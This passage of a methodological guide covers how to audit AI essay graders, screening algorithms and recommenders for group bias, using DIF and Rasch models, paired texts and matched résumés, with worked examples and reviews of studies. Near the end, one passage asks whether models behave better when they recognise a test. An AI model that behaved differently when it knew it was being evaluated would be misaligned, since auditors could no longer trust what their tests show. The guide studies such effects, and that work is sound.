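Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS recommend the same comparison as a routine check in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024). They advise running a DIF analysis on the human marks, then one on the machine's marks, and comparing the results. Without human marks, an auditor can still run a DIF analysis on the AI's marks but cannot tell a faulty question from a faulty grader.

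It is safer to compare the two analyses group by group, keeping the sign of the DIF. If human markers are 0.2 standard deviations too harsh on a group and the AI is 0.2 too lenient, the size of the DIF is the same in both, but the AI has raised the group's marks by 0.4 relative to the human markers. Kwako and colleagues also compared each language group separately and found no significant differences between BERT and the human markers.

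*aiDIF*, a package for the statistical language R, automates this comparison for item response models. For each item it calculates a quantity called DASB:

DASB = (d_focal − d_reference under AI marking) − (d_focal − d_reference under human marking)

where d is the item's intercept, its easiness on the log-odds scale. If the focal group's intercept is 0.3 lower than the reference group's under human marking and 0.8 lower under AI marking, DASB is −0.5. If it is 0.8 lower under both, DASB is 0, because the AI has reproduced whatever the human marking showed. This is a difference-in-differences: the auditor measures a gap in two conditions and subtracts one from the other.

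The calculation needs four sets of estimates, one for each combination of group and type of marking. Each set can have its own zero point, and any mismatch adds the same constant to every item's DASB. That constant looks exactly like the effect of an AI that is uniformly harsher on one group. To deal with this, the auditor can supply estimates already on a common scale, or the package can estimate the constant by Halpin's robust scaling method, which assumes that most items have no DASB.

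Like robust scaling in general, the second option will fail if the AI is biased on most of what it marks. The auditor can then set the scale with multiple-choice questions, because their marks do not depend on who grades the essays.

The default settings also assume that the two sets of marks come from different answers. When they come from the same answers, their errors tend to be correlated, and the difference between the gaps is less uncertain than the software reports. If each gap has a standard error of 0.15, the default gives the difference a standard error of 0.21. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the correct figure is about 0.09. The default will therefore miss some real differences unless the auditor supplies the correlation. The package's introduction demonstrates the software on a built-in example and reports no results from a real exam.

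Human marking is expensive, so an auditor will usually re-mark only a sample. A random sample from each group and task category is safer than a selection of answers that look hard to a marker, because people and language models can find different cases hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, where they compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight models on 1,600 summaries of news articles, each rated for four qualities. They counted a case as hard for people or for models if that group's ratings were unusually far from what a statistical model of the raters predicted. On factual consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people, while on coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Overall, the difficulty of a case for people was only weakly correlated with its difficulty for the models (0.145).

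### The many-facet Rasch model

When several graders mark the same answers on several criteria, one model can estimate everything together. The many-facet Rasch model gives each answer a quality θ, each criterion a difficulty δ and each grader a severity α. A further set of terms τ describes how hard it is to move from one mark to the next. To test for DRF, the auditor adds a term β for each combination of grader and group:

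log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

P_k is the probability that the grader gives mark k, and P_k−1 is the probability of the mark just below. A positive β means the grader grades that group's answers more harshly than equally good answers from others.

For a grader that gives 0, 1 or 2 points, suppose τ₁ = −1, τ₂ = 1 and β = 0.4 for the focal group. The expected score for an average answer (θ − δ − α = 0) is 1.00 points for a reference student and 0.83 for a focal student. For an excellent answer (θ − δ − α = 3), the expected scores are 1.88 and 1.82. The bias is the same size in log-odds for both answers, but it lowers the expected score by 0.17 points for the average answer and only 0.05 for the excellent one, because the excellent answer is already close to the maximum.

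As with the item response models, the marks alone cannot determine the zero point of the scale, so a bias shared by all the graders looks like a difference in answer quality. An auditor who compares AI graders only with each other can measure how each one differs from the rest, but needs human marks or other outside evidence to find out whether they all share a bias.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used human ratings to set the zero point. Their models rated social media comments, rather than student work, on ten questions about hatefulness, and the groups were the people the comments attacked. The researchers measured each comment's hatefulness on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. They had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 5,990 comments and estimated a β for each model and each of 14 target groups.

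Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the human scale predicted, and they generally did so less readily for comments about gay people. These terms measure how far the models depart from the average human rater, so they don't show which is right. If people tend to underrate hatred of Muslims, the models may be closer to the truth. Similarly, a grader that marks a group's essays higher than human markers do may be more accurate if those markers tend to underrate the group.

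The study also found that putting the ten questions in reverse order made four of the nine models significantly less likely to rate comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. An audit therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and rewording the marking instructions calls for a new audit.

Duolingo uses DRF analysis to check all the automated scorers for open-ended writing and speaking tasks on its English Test, which many universities accept as proof of English proficiency (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality*, 2024). The analysis controls for the quality of the response and covers both the final scores and the individual features behind them, such as the rate of grammatical errors. For the writing task, the data include roughly equal numbers of men and women from seven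 first-language backgrounds, such as Arabic, Telugu and Spanish. Burstein and colleagues don't report the size of any differences found.

### Severity, versions and shared impressions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited AI graders using a many-facet model without a group term. The audit was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and decision rules fixed before data collection. Twelve language models from four providers each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 essays by American students. Neither collection records the students' demographic groups, so the audit could not test for DRF, but several of its results are relevant to anyone who does.

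On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. The models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looks only at correlations would miss this difference in severity. On the American essays, two trained human markers differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, and the models by 15% to 33%.

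A grader that is equally harsh on everybody has no DRF, but it can still change the gap between groups' pass rates. Suppose two groups average 75 and 65, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 60. Their pass rates are 93% and 69%. If the grader takes 10 points off every essay, the rates become 69% and 31%, and the gap grows from 24 percentage points to 38. A DRF analysis would not detect this, so the auditor has to check severity separately.

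Severity also changed with every version update that Sunkavalli examined. The average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. If a school's language-support classes hand in their essays after such an update and everyone else before it, the resulting difference in marks will look like group bias. An auditor should record which version marked each answer and compare only answers marked by the same version.

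Sunkavalli tested a way to catch such changes by marking a fixed set of essays with both the old and new versions. Twenty essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Detecting a change in how a grader treats one group relative to another takes many more. Finding a 19-point difference between two groups' shifts 80% of the time requires about 250 essays from each group, if the change in an essay's mark between versions has a standard deviation of 75 points, which is typical of Sunkavalli's data.

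When a model gives several sub-scores in one response, its overall impression of the essay affects all of them, which psychometricians call a halo. In a later test on six of the cheaper models, scoring each of the exam's five competencies in a separate request cut the median residual correlation between sub-scores from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models' halo was worse than that of trained human markers. But a halo can make a penalty for informal grammar lower the score for "argument" too, so a bias in one category may appear in all of them. Separate requests make it easier to find where the bias started.

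### Paired texts

With paired texts, an auditor doesn't need to match different answers by quality. The auditor takes an answer, changes its dialect or style while keeping its content, and has the grader mark both versions. They are of equal quality by construction, so any difference between the marks comes from the change or from random variation in the marking.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, used 20 questions each in maths, programming and essay writing. The researchers wrote a good answer to each question and made three altered versions, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. An informal maths answer might include "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open-weight models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The researchers prompted them to judge only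 whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

They penalised all three in the essays. The table shows the average change in the mark.

| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Only one of the 12 comparisons in maths and programming was significant, a drop of 0.4 points in Qwen's marks for maths answers with non-native phrasing. Twelve tests of a fair grader would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. The researchers conclude that bias grows with the subjectivity of the task.

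The essay result is strong evidence that these two models still respond to style when told to ignore it. It is weaker evidence about how much unfairness students would face, because the researchers wrote the answers, and a real student's informal essay would rarely be informal throughout. Content is also harder to keep constant in an essay than in a calculation, since an argument in slang may be less precise. Some teachers would count a formal tone as part of good essay writing. The prompt told the models not to, but a school's marking scheme might allow it.

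Meng and colleagues took 5,875 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10 from the same public collection as Sunkavalli's English essays. They had GPT-4o mark each one from 0 to 100 on content, ignoring language errors. A program then introduced spelling mistakes, Spanish nouns ("Tierra" for "Earth"), related Spanish words ("océano" for "ocean") or mixed phrases such as "en la Earth". It changed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the places where each change was possible.

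GPT-4o also marked every original essay a second time, which showed how much its marks vary when nothing changes. This baseline mattered because the researchers had sorted the essays into four bands by their first mark. The lowest band includes some essays that got low first marks by chance, so its marks tend to rise on a second marking regardless of how the grader treats Spanish nouns, an effect called regression to the mean. In that band, the marks of essays with Spanish words did rise on average, but by less than the marks of unchanged essays. Without the baseline, an auditor would have concluded that GPT-4o rewards weak writers for using Spanish.

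All four kinds of change lowered marks relative to the baseline. Spelling mistakes had the largest effect, but the comparison is not quite fair, because 20% of all the words in an essay is far more than 20% of its nouns. The effects on the average mark were generally small, but the marks also became less consistent. Among low-scoring essays with 40% of the possible related Spanish words inserted, one went from 15 to 60 and another from 45 to 0. Such errors cancel out in the average but still give individual students the wrong mark.

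A paired test measures how a grader responds to a feature of the text. To predict a gap between groups, the auditor also needs to know how common the feature is in each group. Suppose 60% of the focal group's essays and 5% of the reference group's have non-native phrasing like that in the March study. LLaMA's penalty of 1.35 points would then produce a gap of 0.55 × 1.35 = 0.74 points between equally good sets of essays. If the feature were equally common in both groups, the penalty would still be unfair to the students who write that way, but it would produce no gap between the groups.

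### False bias from a bounded scale

The marks in these experiments are capped at 10 or 100, which can create the appearance of bias where there is none. Suppose an AI grader has to fit its underlying judgement of each essay to a scale from 1 to 10, and informal language lowers that judgement by exactly 2 points for everyone. Half the reference group's essays would get a 9 and half an 11, if the scale went that far. Half the focal group's would get a 7 and half a 9.

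| | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying judgement of formal version | 9 and 11 | 7 and 9 |
| Marks for formal version | 9 and 10 (average 9.5) | 7 and 9 (average 8) |
| Marks for informal version | 7 and 9 (average 8) | 5 and 7 (average 6) |
| Average change | −1.5 | −2 |

The difference-in-differences is half a point against the focal group, although the grader treated every essay identically. Without a maximum mark, the best reference essays would have scored a point above the top of the scale, so part of their penalty did not lower their marks. The reverse happens at the bottom of a scale, where essays that already have the lowest mark cannot lose any more.

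A bounded scale can also hide real bias. Suppose the groups swap places, so the focal group is now the stronger one, and the grader lowers its judgement of informal essays by 2.5 points for the focal group and 2 for the reference group. If it can give half points, the focal group's average score falls from 9.5 to 7.5 and the reference group's from 8 to 6. Both averages fall by 2 points, so the scores don't show the extra half point taken from the focal group.

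The March study's conclusion about maths is less convincing than its finding for programming. Both models gave most maths answers nearly perfect marks whatever the style, and their marks had almost no correlation with the researchers' own. A style penalty may have existed but been too small to bring an answer below the top mark. In programming, the models' marks had a correlation of about 0.48 with the researchers' marks and still barely changed with style.

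Marks can also bunch towards the middle of a scale without reaching its ends. Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4 mark essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, and from Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. When human markers gave an essay 1, 2 or 3 out of 6, GPT-4's median mark was one point higher, and when they gave it a 6, GPT-4's median was one point lower. If most focal-group essays have a human mark of 3 and most reference-group essays a 6, the human gap is 3 points and GPT-4's gap is about 1. Comparing the gaps would suggest that GPT-4 favours the focal group by about 2 points, even though it would have treated essays with the same human mark the same way, whoever wrote them.

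Some of this bunching may not be real, because essays with extreme human marks are partly lucky or unlucky, and a second marker would also tend to place them nearer the middle. Sunkavalli checked for this with American essays that two trained people had marked independently. He sorted the essays by the first person's marks and compared the models' marks with the second person's, so that luck in the first mark could not affect the result. The bunching was real for two of the four sets of essays, absent for one and reversed for the last, so an auditor cannot assume that a grader will show bunching or its reverse.

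The auditor can report what share of each group's marks is at the top or bottom of the scale, and repeat the analysis without pairs whose original mark is at either end. Comparing groups within each level of quality, instead of subtracting one overall gap from another, removes much of the distortion caused by the limits of the scale. So does a model for ordered marks, such as the many-facet Rasch model, because in these models a given bias lowers marks by fewer points near the ends of the scale. None of these methods can measure a penalty if nearly every answer gets full marks. In that case, the auditor needs harder questions, weaker answers or a finer scale.

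### A grader that never sees the group

*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, July 2026) combines several of these designs in one procedure. It is a technical disclosure, a public description of an invention. The procedure is intended for a school system in which an AI's marks help decide whether a student moves on to the next level.

The AI first marks every answer as it would in normal use, and the software prevents it from seeing the student's group. The audit then joins the marks to a separate table of groups, matches answers on human ratings of competence, calculates a standardization index for each group and assigns the A, B and C classes. A further test compares pairs of equally competent answers in different registers, such as standard English and African American Vernacular English, and checks that the focal group's answer is not marked lower than the other by more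 than a set tolerance.

The last step is to sign off the grader as fair only if people have rated the answers, the pairs are real and not synthetic, no DIF flag affects a decision about students, and the paired test finds no group bias. This rule prevents a company from passing an audit with data it generated for the purpose. For example, the answers in the March 2026 study would not count, because the researchers wrote them.

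Separating marking from auditing ensures that the audit tests the grader students actually face. It does not make the grader fair, and the disclosure does not rely on it for that. An answer in African American Vernacular English can reveal its writer's likely group without any label, so the procedure needs the DIF analysis and the paired test.

Some of the other rules can let bias through. The procedure uses human ratings as the matching variable, so it will miss a bias that the raters share with the AI. It also flags only differences against the focal group, so a grader that is too lenient towards that group, and therefore unfair to everyone else, can pass.

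If an audit requires no flags and makes 40 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair grader will pass only 13% of the time. Requiring a difference to reach a minimum size as well as significance, as the A, B and C classes do, makes false alarms rarer but also makes an audit easier to pass with little data. A better rule would also require enough answers from each group to detect a difference of a stated size. The disclosure's abstract describes the procedure but gives no results from running it.

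## Auditing recommenders and screening systems

Unlike an essay grade, a recommendation can't be checked by a second marker. When the invented recruitment site shortlists one candidate over another, there is no answer key to show whether it chose well, and the rejected candidate never gets the chance to show it was wrong. An auditor who wants to compare equally good candidates therefore has to decide first what "equally good" means.

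### The fair attribute

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adapted DIF to algorithms and called the result differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). The auditor needs to know each person's group, the decision D (1 for shortlisted, say, and 0 for not) and a fair attribute W. The fair attribute is the variable, or set of variables, that the auditor accepts as a legitimate basis for the decision. For a shortlist, it might be the score on a sample of the work. An algorithm shows DAF if, at some value of W,

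P(D = 1 | W, focal group) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, reference group)

This is the definition of DIF, with a decision replacing the correct answer and W replacing ability. But a psychometrician estimates ability from many answers, while an auditor chooses W, and two careful auditors may choose differently.

Like DIF, DAF can be uniform or non-uniform. An algorithm without DAF satisfies what computer scientists call conditional statistical parity, as long as the DAF analysis and the parity condition use the same legitimate variables. Plain statistical parity requires only equal overall rates. The invented shortlist satisfies it because both groups have a 54% success rate, even though one group receives a ten-point penalty at every level of leadership.

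DAF adds the split into types and a set of ready-made tests. The auditor can run the Mantel-Haenszel test on bands of W, or a logistic regression with group and group-by-W terms. Residual tests also work if a machine-learning prediction of the decision from W replaces the item response curve. The auditor can use a later outcome as W, such as whether a borrower repaid. If there is then no DAF, the groups have equal error rates, a criterion known as separation or equalised odds.

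### Which children repeat a year

Suk and Han tried the method on an algorithm for deciding which American children should repeat kindergarten. Their data covered 11,532 children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. A random forest trained on schools' actual decisions estimated each child's probability of repeating the year. Its 60 inputs included gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity and poverty, along with test scores, teachers' ratings and the number of books at home. The algorithm held a child back if the probability reached a cut-off, and the researchers tried six cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.50. They combined six scores from tests of reading, maths and general knowledge into a single fair attribute.

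The raw rates of repeating differed significantly at every cut-off for all four group variables. At cut-offs of 0.40 and below, all the methods found DAF for gender, race and ethnicity, and much of it was non-uniform. For poverty, only the residual tests found any. Above 0.40, the tests mostly found none, and Suk and Han concluded that a cut-off in this range can make the algorithm free of DAF.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the p-values alone, because a higher cut-off also leaves fewer children to compare. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) uses the Black and white children from the same survey. Their average estimated probability of repeating is only 0.039, so very few of them can have had a probability near 0.50.

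When positive decisions are rare, their number largely determines what a test can detect. The table shows approximately how often a test at the 5% level would detect an odds ratio of 1.49, the size used in the 2023 paper's simulations. The last column uses the proportions in the 2024 paper, where 16% of the children were Black.

| Children held back | Two groups of equal size | Groups split 84% to 16% |
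|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 83% |
| 200 | 81% | 54% |
| 100 | 51% | 31% |
| 60 | 34% | 20% |

In the 2023 simulations, the tests for uniform DAF detected this odds ratio about 97% of the time, but those simulations had 2,000 people and far more balanced decisions.

Some evidence points the other way, because the raw comparison was still significant at a cut-off of 0.50, so the data could still reveal some group differences. But a raw gap includes impact and is often much larger than the gap between matched children. The high cut-off may also really be fairer, since it affects only children with a very high predicted probability of repeating under the forest, and the groups may differ less among those children.

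An auditor can separate these explanations by reporting the odds ratio, its confidence interval and the number of children held back at each cut-off. Lost power is the likely explanation if the ratio stays near 1.5 while the interval widens, whereas a ratio that moves towards 1 suggests a real improvement. The auditor can also compare the forest's probabilities before applying any cut-off, which uses all 11,532 children instead of the few held back.

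### When the fair attribute carries the bias

The kindergarten tests came from outside the algorithm. Recruiters rarely have such a good measure and may be tempted to match candidates on a skill tag from their profiles or a past manager's rating, but either can contain the group bias the auditor is looking for.

Suppose 80% of capable leaders in the reference group have a "leadership" tag, but only 50% of equally capable leaders in the focal group do, because managers give out the title "team lead" unevenly. The site recommends a management job to 60% of people with the tag and 20% of people without it, whatever their group. It therefore recommends the job to 52% of the capable reference-group leaders and 40% of the focal-group ones. An auditor who matches on the tag will find no DAF.

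A biased attribute can also make a fair system look unfair. If managers underrate leaders from the focal group, a site that judged those leaders correctly would seem to favour them. Similarly, a fair AI grader can seem to favour a group that human markers grade too harshly.

Adding more variables to W does not solve this. If W contains every input the algorithm uses, and the group label isn't among them, people with the same W always get the same decision, so the audit can never find DAF. If W contains too little, real differences in qualification will look like DAF. Suk and Han suggest that researchers with little knowledge of the subject could choose W from the data, for instance by looking for the variables that most improve prediction accuracy. That is risky here, since a variable such as the tag may predict decisions well because both reflect the same bias.

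Their second paper warns that a poorly chosen or badly measured attribute can produce misleading conclusions, and advises involving the people who design and use the algorithm. An auditor should also repeat the analysis with several plausible attributes. If the leadership gap is 12 points after matching on a work sample but zero after matching on the tag, the auditor should next find out who gets the tag.

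Another option is to do without a fair attribute. In *Differential Parity*, Yu, Xi and Shetty compare two sets of decisions about the same people and ask whether the difference between them depends on group. In their example, one recruiter rates women a point higher than a colleague does and men two points lower. The first recruiter favours women by three points relative to the colleague, but the comparison doesn't show which of them is fair. Comparing an AI grader's marks with human marks on the same answers is similar. An employer could test a screening system against a set of past decisions that most people involved accept as fair, but the test would miss any bias the two sets share.

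When two recruiters have seen different applicants, the method compares the recruiters using a model trained on one recruiter's decisions. The model predicts a rating for every applicant, and the auditor compares the model's errors by group for each recruiter. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rates of false alarms and missed differences were both below 0.1.

### Combinations of groups

DAF, like DIF, can mainly affect people in a combination of groups, such as Black women. Suk and Han call DAF interactive if, among people with the same W, the gap associated with one characteristic, such as race, depends on another, such as gender.

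Whether DAF counts as interactive can depend on the scale. Suppose the recruitment site shortlists 20% of white men, 10% of white women and 10% of Black men, all equally qualified. If the penalties for being a woman and for being Black each subtract ten percentage points, the expected rate for Black women is 0%. If each penalty halves the rate, the expected rate is 5%. An actual rate of 5% is therefore an interaction on the first scale but not on the second. Black women have the lowest rate either way, so an auditor should also report the rates themselves.

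One of the paper's examples is an existing algorithm that recommends which students in Colombia should receive cash payments. Its developers trained it without considering fairness. It recommended payments for 59.4% of girls who were old for their school grade, compared with 73.9% of other girls, 75.3% of boys who were old for their grade, and 74.7% of other boys. Across all ages, it recommended payments for about 75% of boys and 71% of girls, so an audit by gender alone would have found a gap of only four points.

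The fair attribute was SISBEN, the poverty index Colombia uses to allocate social programmes. Among the poorest students the four groups had similar chances, but as the index rose, the older girls' chances fell rapidly while the others' stayed fairly stable. This is strong evidence of DAF given that attribute. An official who thought the money should go where it most helps keep students in school would match on expected benefit instead, and the result might be different.

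The results from the kindergarten data were less clear. A logistic regression found no interactive DAF between gender and race at any cut-off from 0.20 to 0.30, while a method that shrinks small effects to zero found some at certain cut-offs. The samples contained only 670 Black boys and 663 Black girls. In simulations with 500 people in each of four subgroups, the logistic test detected a moderate interaction 80% of the time, and the shrinkage method detected it less than half the time.

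### Searching for the affected group

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts tree methods that psychometricians use to find differential item functioning (DIF) so that they work with any model whose predictions the auditor can check against observed results. The auditor doesn't have to name the groups in advance.

Suppose the site predicts the scores of 400 candidates before they do a work sample. The predictions are 0.3 points too low on average for the 100 youngest and right on average for the other 300, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. FairTree sorts the candidates by age, subtracts the overall average error from each candidate's error and keeps a running total of the results. After the 100th candidate, the total is 22.5 points below zero. Dividing 22.5 by the standard deviation of all the errors (0.52) times the square root of 400 gives 2.2. If the errors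 were unrelated to age, the largest such value at any point in the sequence would exceed 1.36 only 5% of the time. FairTree therefore detects the problem and splits the candidates by age after the 100th, where the average error changes.

A second test uses squared errors to look for groups for which the model's predictions are unreliable, even if they are right on average. Systematic underestimates may call for a change in how the developer trains the model, while erratic predictions often mean that the model has seen too little data from the group.

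FairTree is less likely to detect bias in small groups. In a sample of 500 people where one group's average error was half a standard deviation larger, it detected the difference 91% of the time if that group had 100 members and 32% of the time if it had 50. It can also attribute bias to the wrong characteristic. In one simulation, a system marked down essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always found a problem but attributed it to the topic only 66% of the time.

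An audit that needs observed results is of limited use with recommenders. An employer learns how well people do the job only after hiring them, so it has no results for applicants the system screened out. If the system is too harsh on women, those who get through will tend to do better than it predicted, which can be a useful clue.

### Ranked lists and exposure

Most recommenders produce a ranking instead of a yes-or-no decision. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) distinguishes fairness to users, who should get equally good recommendations, from fairness to the items in the list, which should get a fair share of exposure. On a job site, a nurse is both a user who sees a ranked list of vacancies and an item in the ranked list of nurses that a hospital sees.

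Exposure falls quickly down a list. A common way to represent this is to give the candidate at rank r an exposure of

1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)

which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.29 in tenth. Take ten equally qualified candidates, five from each group, and suppose the site scores the reference candidates 0.81 and the focal candidates 0.80. An auditor of the scores would dismiss the difference. But the reference candidates take the first five places, with an average exposure of 0.59, and the others get 0.32.

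DAF extends to this case if the auditor replaces the chance of a favourable decision with average exposure. If W is divided into bands, the calculation is standardization with exposure in place of success rates. Candidates in the same list are not independent, because a place given to one person is unavailable to the others. To measure uncertainty, the auditor should therefore resample whole searches instead of individual candidates. Rampisela's thesis also analyses flaws in existing fairness measures for recommenders, such as some being undefined for certain lists and others being unable to reach their theoretical best score.

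The skill categories behind a ranking need separate checks. Suppose women's "leadership" scores are 5 points lower than those of equally qualified men, and their "technical skill" scores are 1 point higher. If a management job weights leadership at 60% and technical skill at 40%, women end up 2.6 points behind. If a technical job weights them at 10% and 90%, women end up 0.4 points ahead. An audit that pooled equal numbers of both kinds of job would report an average gap of 1.1 points and miss that women are behind only in management jobs.

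Job adverts are harder to audit, because outsiders do not know the qualifications of everyone who might have seen an advert. An auditor can instead run two adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, for jobs that need the same qualifications. If women are 55% of the people who see one and 30% of those who see the other, qualifications cannot explain the difference. The platform may reply that it shows adverts to people who are likely to click. If the auditor accepts predicted interest as the fair attribute, the gap will probably disappear, but the platform predicts interest from past clicks, which depend on the adverts that women and men saw before.

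Very little published work applies differential item functioning (DIF) methods to recommenders. In 2023 Suk and Han knew of no earlier research that had used them to look for bias in machine-learning algorithms. Their own examples are yes-or-no decisions about school years and cash payments. Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores and census data about income. None of these audits covers a ranked list, a job-matching site or advert delivery, so how well the methods work there is largely unknown.

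### Matched résumés

Researchers have audited language models for hiring much more often, usually without choosing a fair attribute. They change the name or another sign of identity on a résumé and compare the model's responses. The qualifications stay identical, as in the paired texts for graders. The audits' results differ even on which group the models favour.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a study by Gaebler, Goel, Huq and Tambe (2024) of applications for teaching jobs. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than white men with the same application, often by just a few percentage points. This held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or described the school district as mostly white. They also calculated the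 adverse impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by another's, but the results were too imprecise to support firm conclusions because such ratios need a lot of data. For example, if a system selects 20 of 50 applicants from each group, the ratio is 1 but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite for gender. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten cases, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Two of the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones.

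Besides their names, the male and female versions differed in their pronouns and in stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used identical descriptions in both versions of 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in four of eight cases. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer might call the descriptions a legitimate clue to personality, so the size of the bias depends on what the auditor holds constant. When the same models recommended jobs, they were only slightly more likely to recommend managerial ones for the male versions.

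The kind of question asked may explain part of the conflict. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reports that Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found the same two models preferred female names when choosing between candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time.

Lukk directly tested the effect of question format on 14 models, using 600 invented appeals for charitable aid. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below white claimants, and there was no gap between Black and white claimants.

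In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with names as the only sign of race and gender. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black candidates' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white candidates' on the five-point scale. Their shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the overall rate was 56%.

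These null results are informative because the audit could have detected fairly small gaps. After 12,000 extra candidate placements in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates larger than 0.052 places. The lending and triage rankings were less precise, and the audit could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings, and the audit reliably recovered those of 0.25 places or more but not those of 0.10 or less.

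Being listed first in the prompt raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the data were not enough to tell reliably which effect was larger. If a recruiter's software lists candidates alphabetically, and surnames differ between ethnic groups, this preference could create a gap between those groups even if the model ignores ethnicity. Shuffling the order for each request would remove that gap.

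The two studies also offer evidence on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. The typical model split a sum of money equally every time when Lukk's appeals differed only in the names, but almost never when the stories differed as well. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121 out of $10,000. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found that models tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The equal treatment may therefore be a sensible response to otherwise identical applications, and it reveals little about how a model treats candidates who differ in the usual ways.

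Comparing named résumés with a nameless one shows whether adding a name changes the score. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Claude model rated a human-resources résumé higher with either a male or a female name than with no name, and a Gemini model marked down a weak résumé for all three racial groups. An auditor who compared only the named versions could find no gap between groups and miss these effects.

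Matched résumés leave out much of what happens in real hiring. Applicants from different groups differ in their career gaps, employers and hobbies, and a model may penalise those differences even if it ignores names. Keita and colleagues mention *PopResume*, by Yu and colleagues (2026), which separates gaps between groups that arise through qualifications from those that arise through stand-ins for group membership. An employer who wants to know how a system treats its own applicants needs a DAF analysis of them as well as matched pairs.

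Even in a controlled experiment, researchers can mistake impact for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions, candidates with Black names had an average rating of 3.01 and those with white names 3.43, because the schedule had accidentally put the Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the same two groups of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39, so the rewording changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

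## Should the evaluator or the auditor know the group?

The résumé audits tested whether changing a candidate's name would change a model's output. A recruitment site can prevent that effect by deleting names, pronouns and any gender or ethnicity fields before the model reads a CV. According to the view called fairness through unawareness, this makes the site fair. Xiang (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers widely consider that view naive, but there are serious arguments for it.

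### The case for a blind evaluator

A blind evaluator applies the same rule to everyone, so two candidates with identical applications get identical scores. Neither gains nor loses because of how other members of their group tend to perform. Those who think employers and teachers should judge people as individuals may find this a decisive reason for blinding, whatever its effect on the gap between groups.

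Anonymous marking relies on the same idea. Universities hide students' names so that markers can't favour or punish an essay because of who wrote it. Keita and colleagues found that AI systems can react to names and pronouns too. Deleting these details would remove that effect. The DistilBERT essay grader showed more kinds of bias when it received demographic labels.

Blindness is also easy to check, because an inspector only has to read the list of inputs. A DIF audit needs a construct, a matching variable and enough people from each group, and competent auditors may disagree about the first two. With a blind system, the company also doesn't have to store ethnicity data that it could leak or misuse. Regulators have found blindness attractive. Xiang describes a rule proposed by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development that would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate-impact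 claims if they used neither protected traits nor close stand-ins for them. The department removed the language about algorithms from the final rule.

### What a blind rule can get wrong

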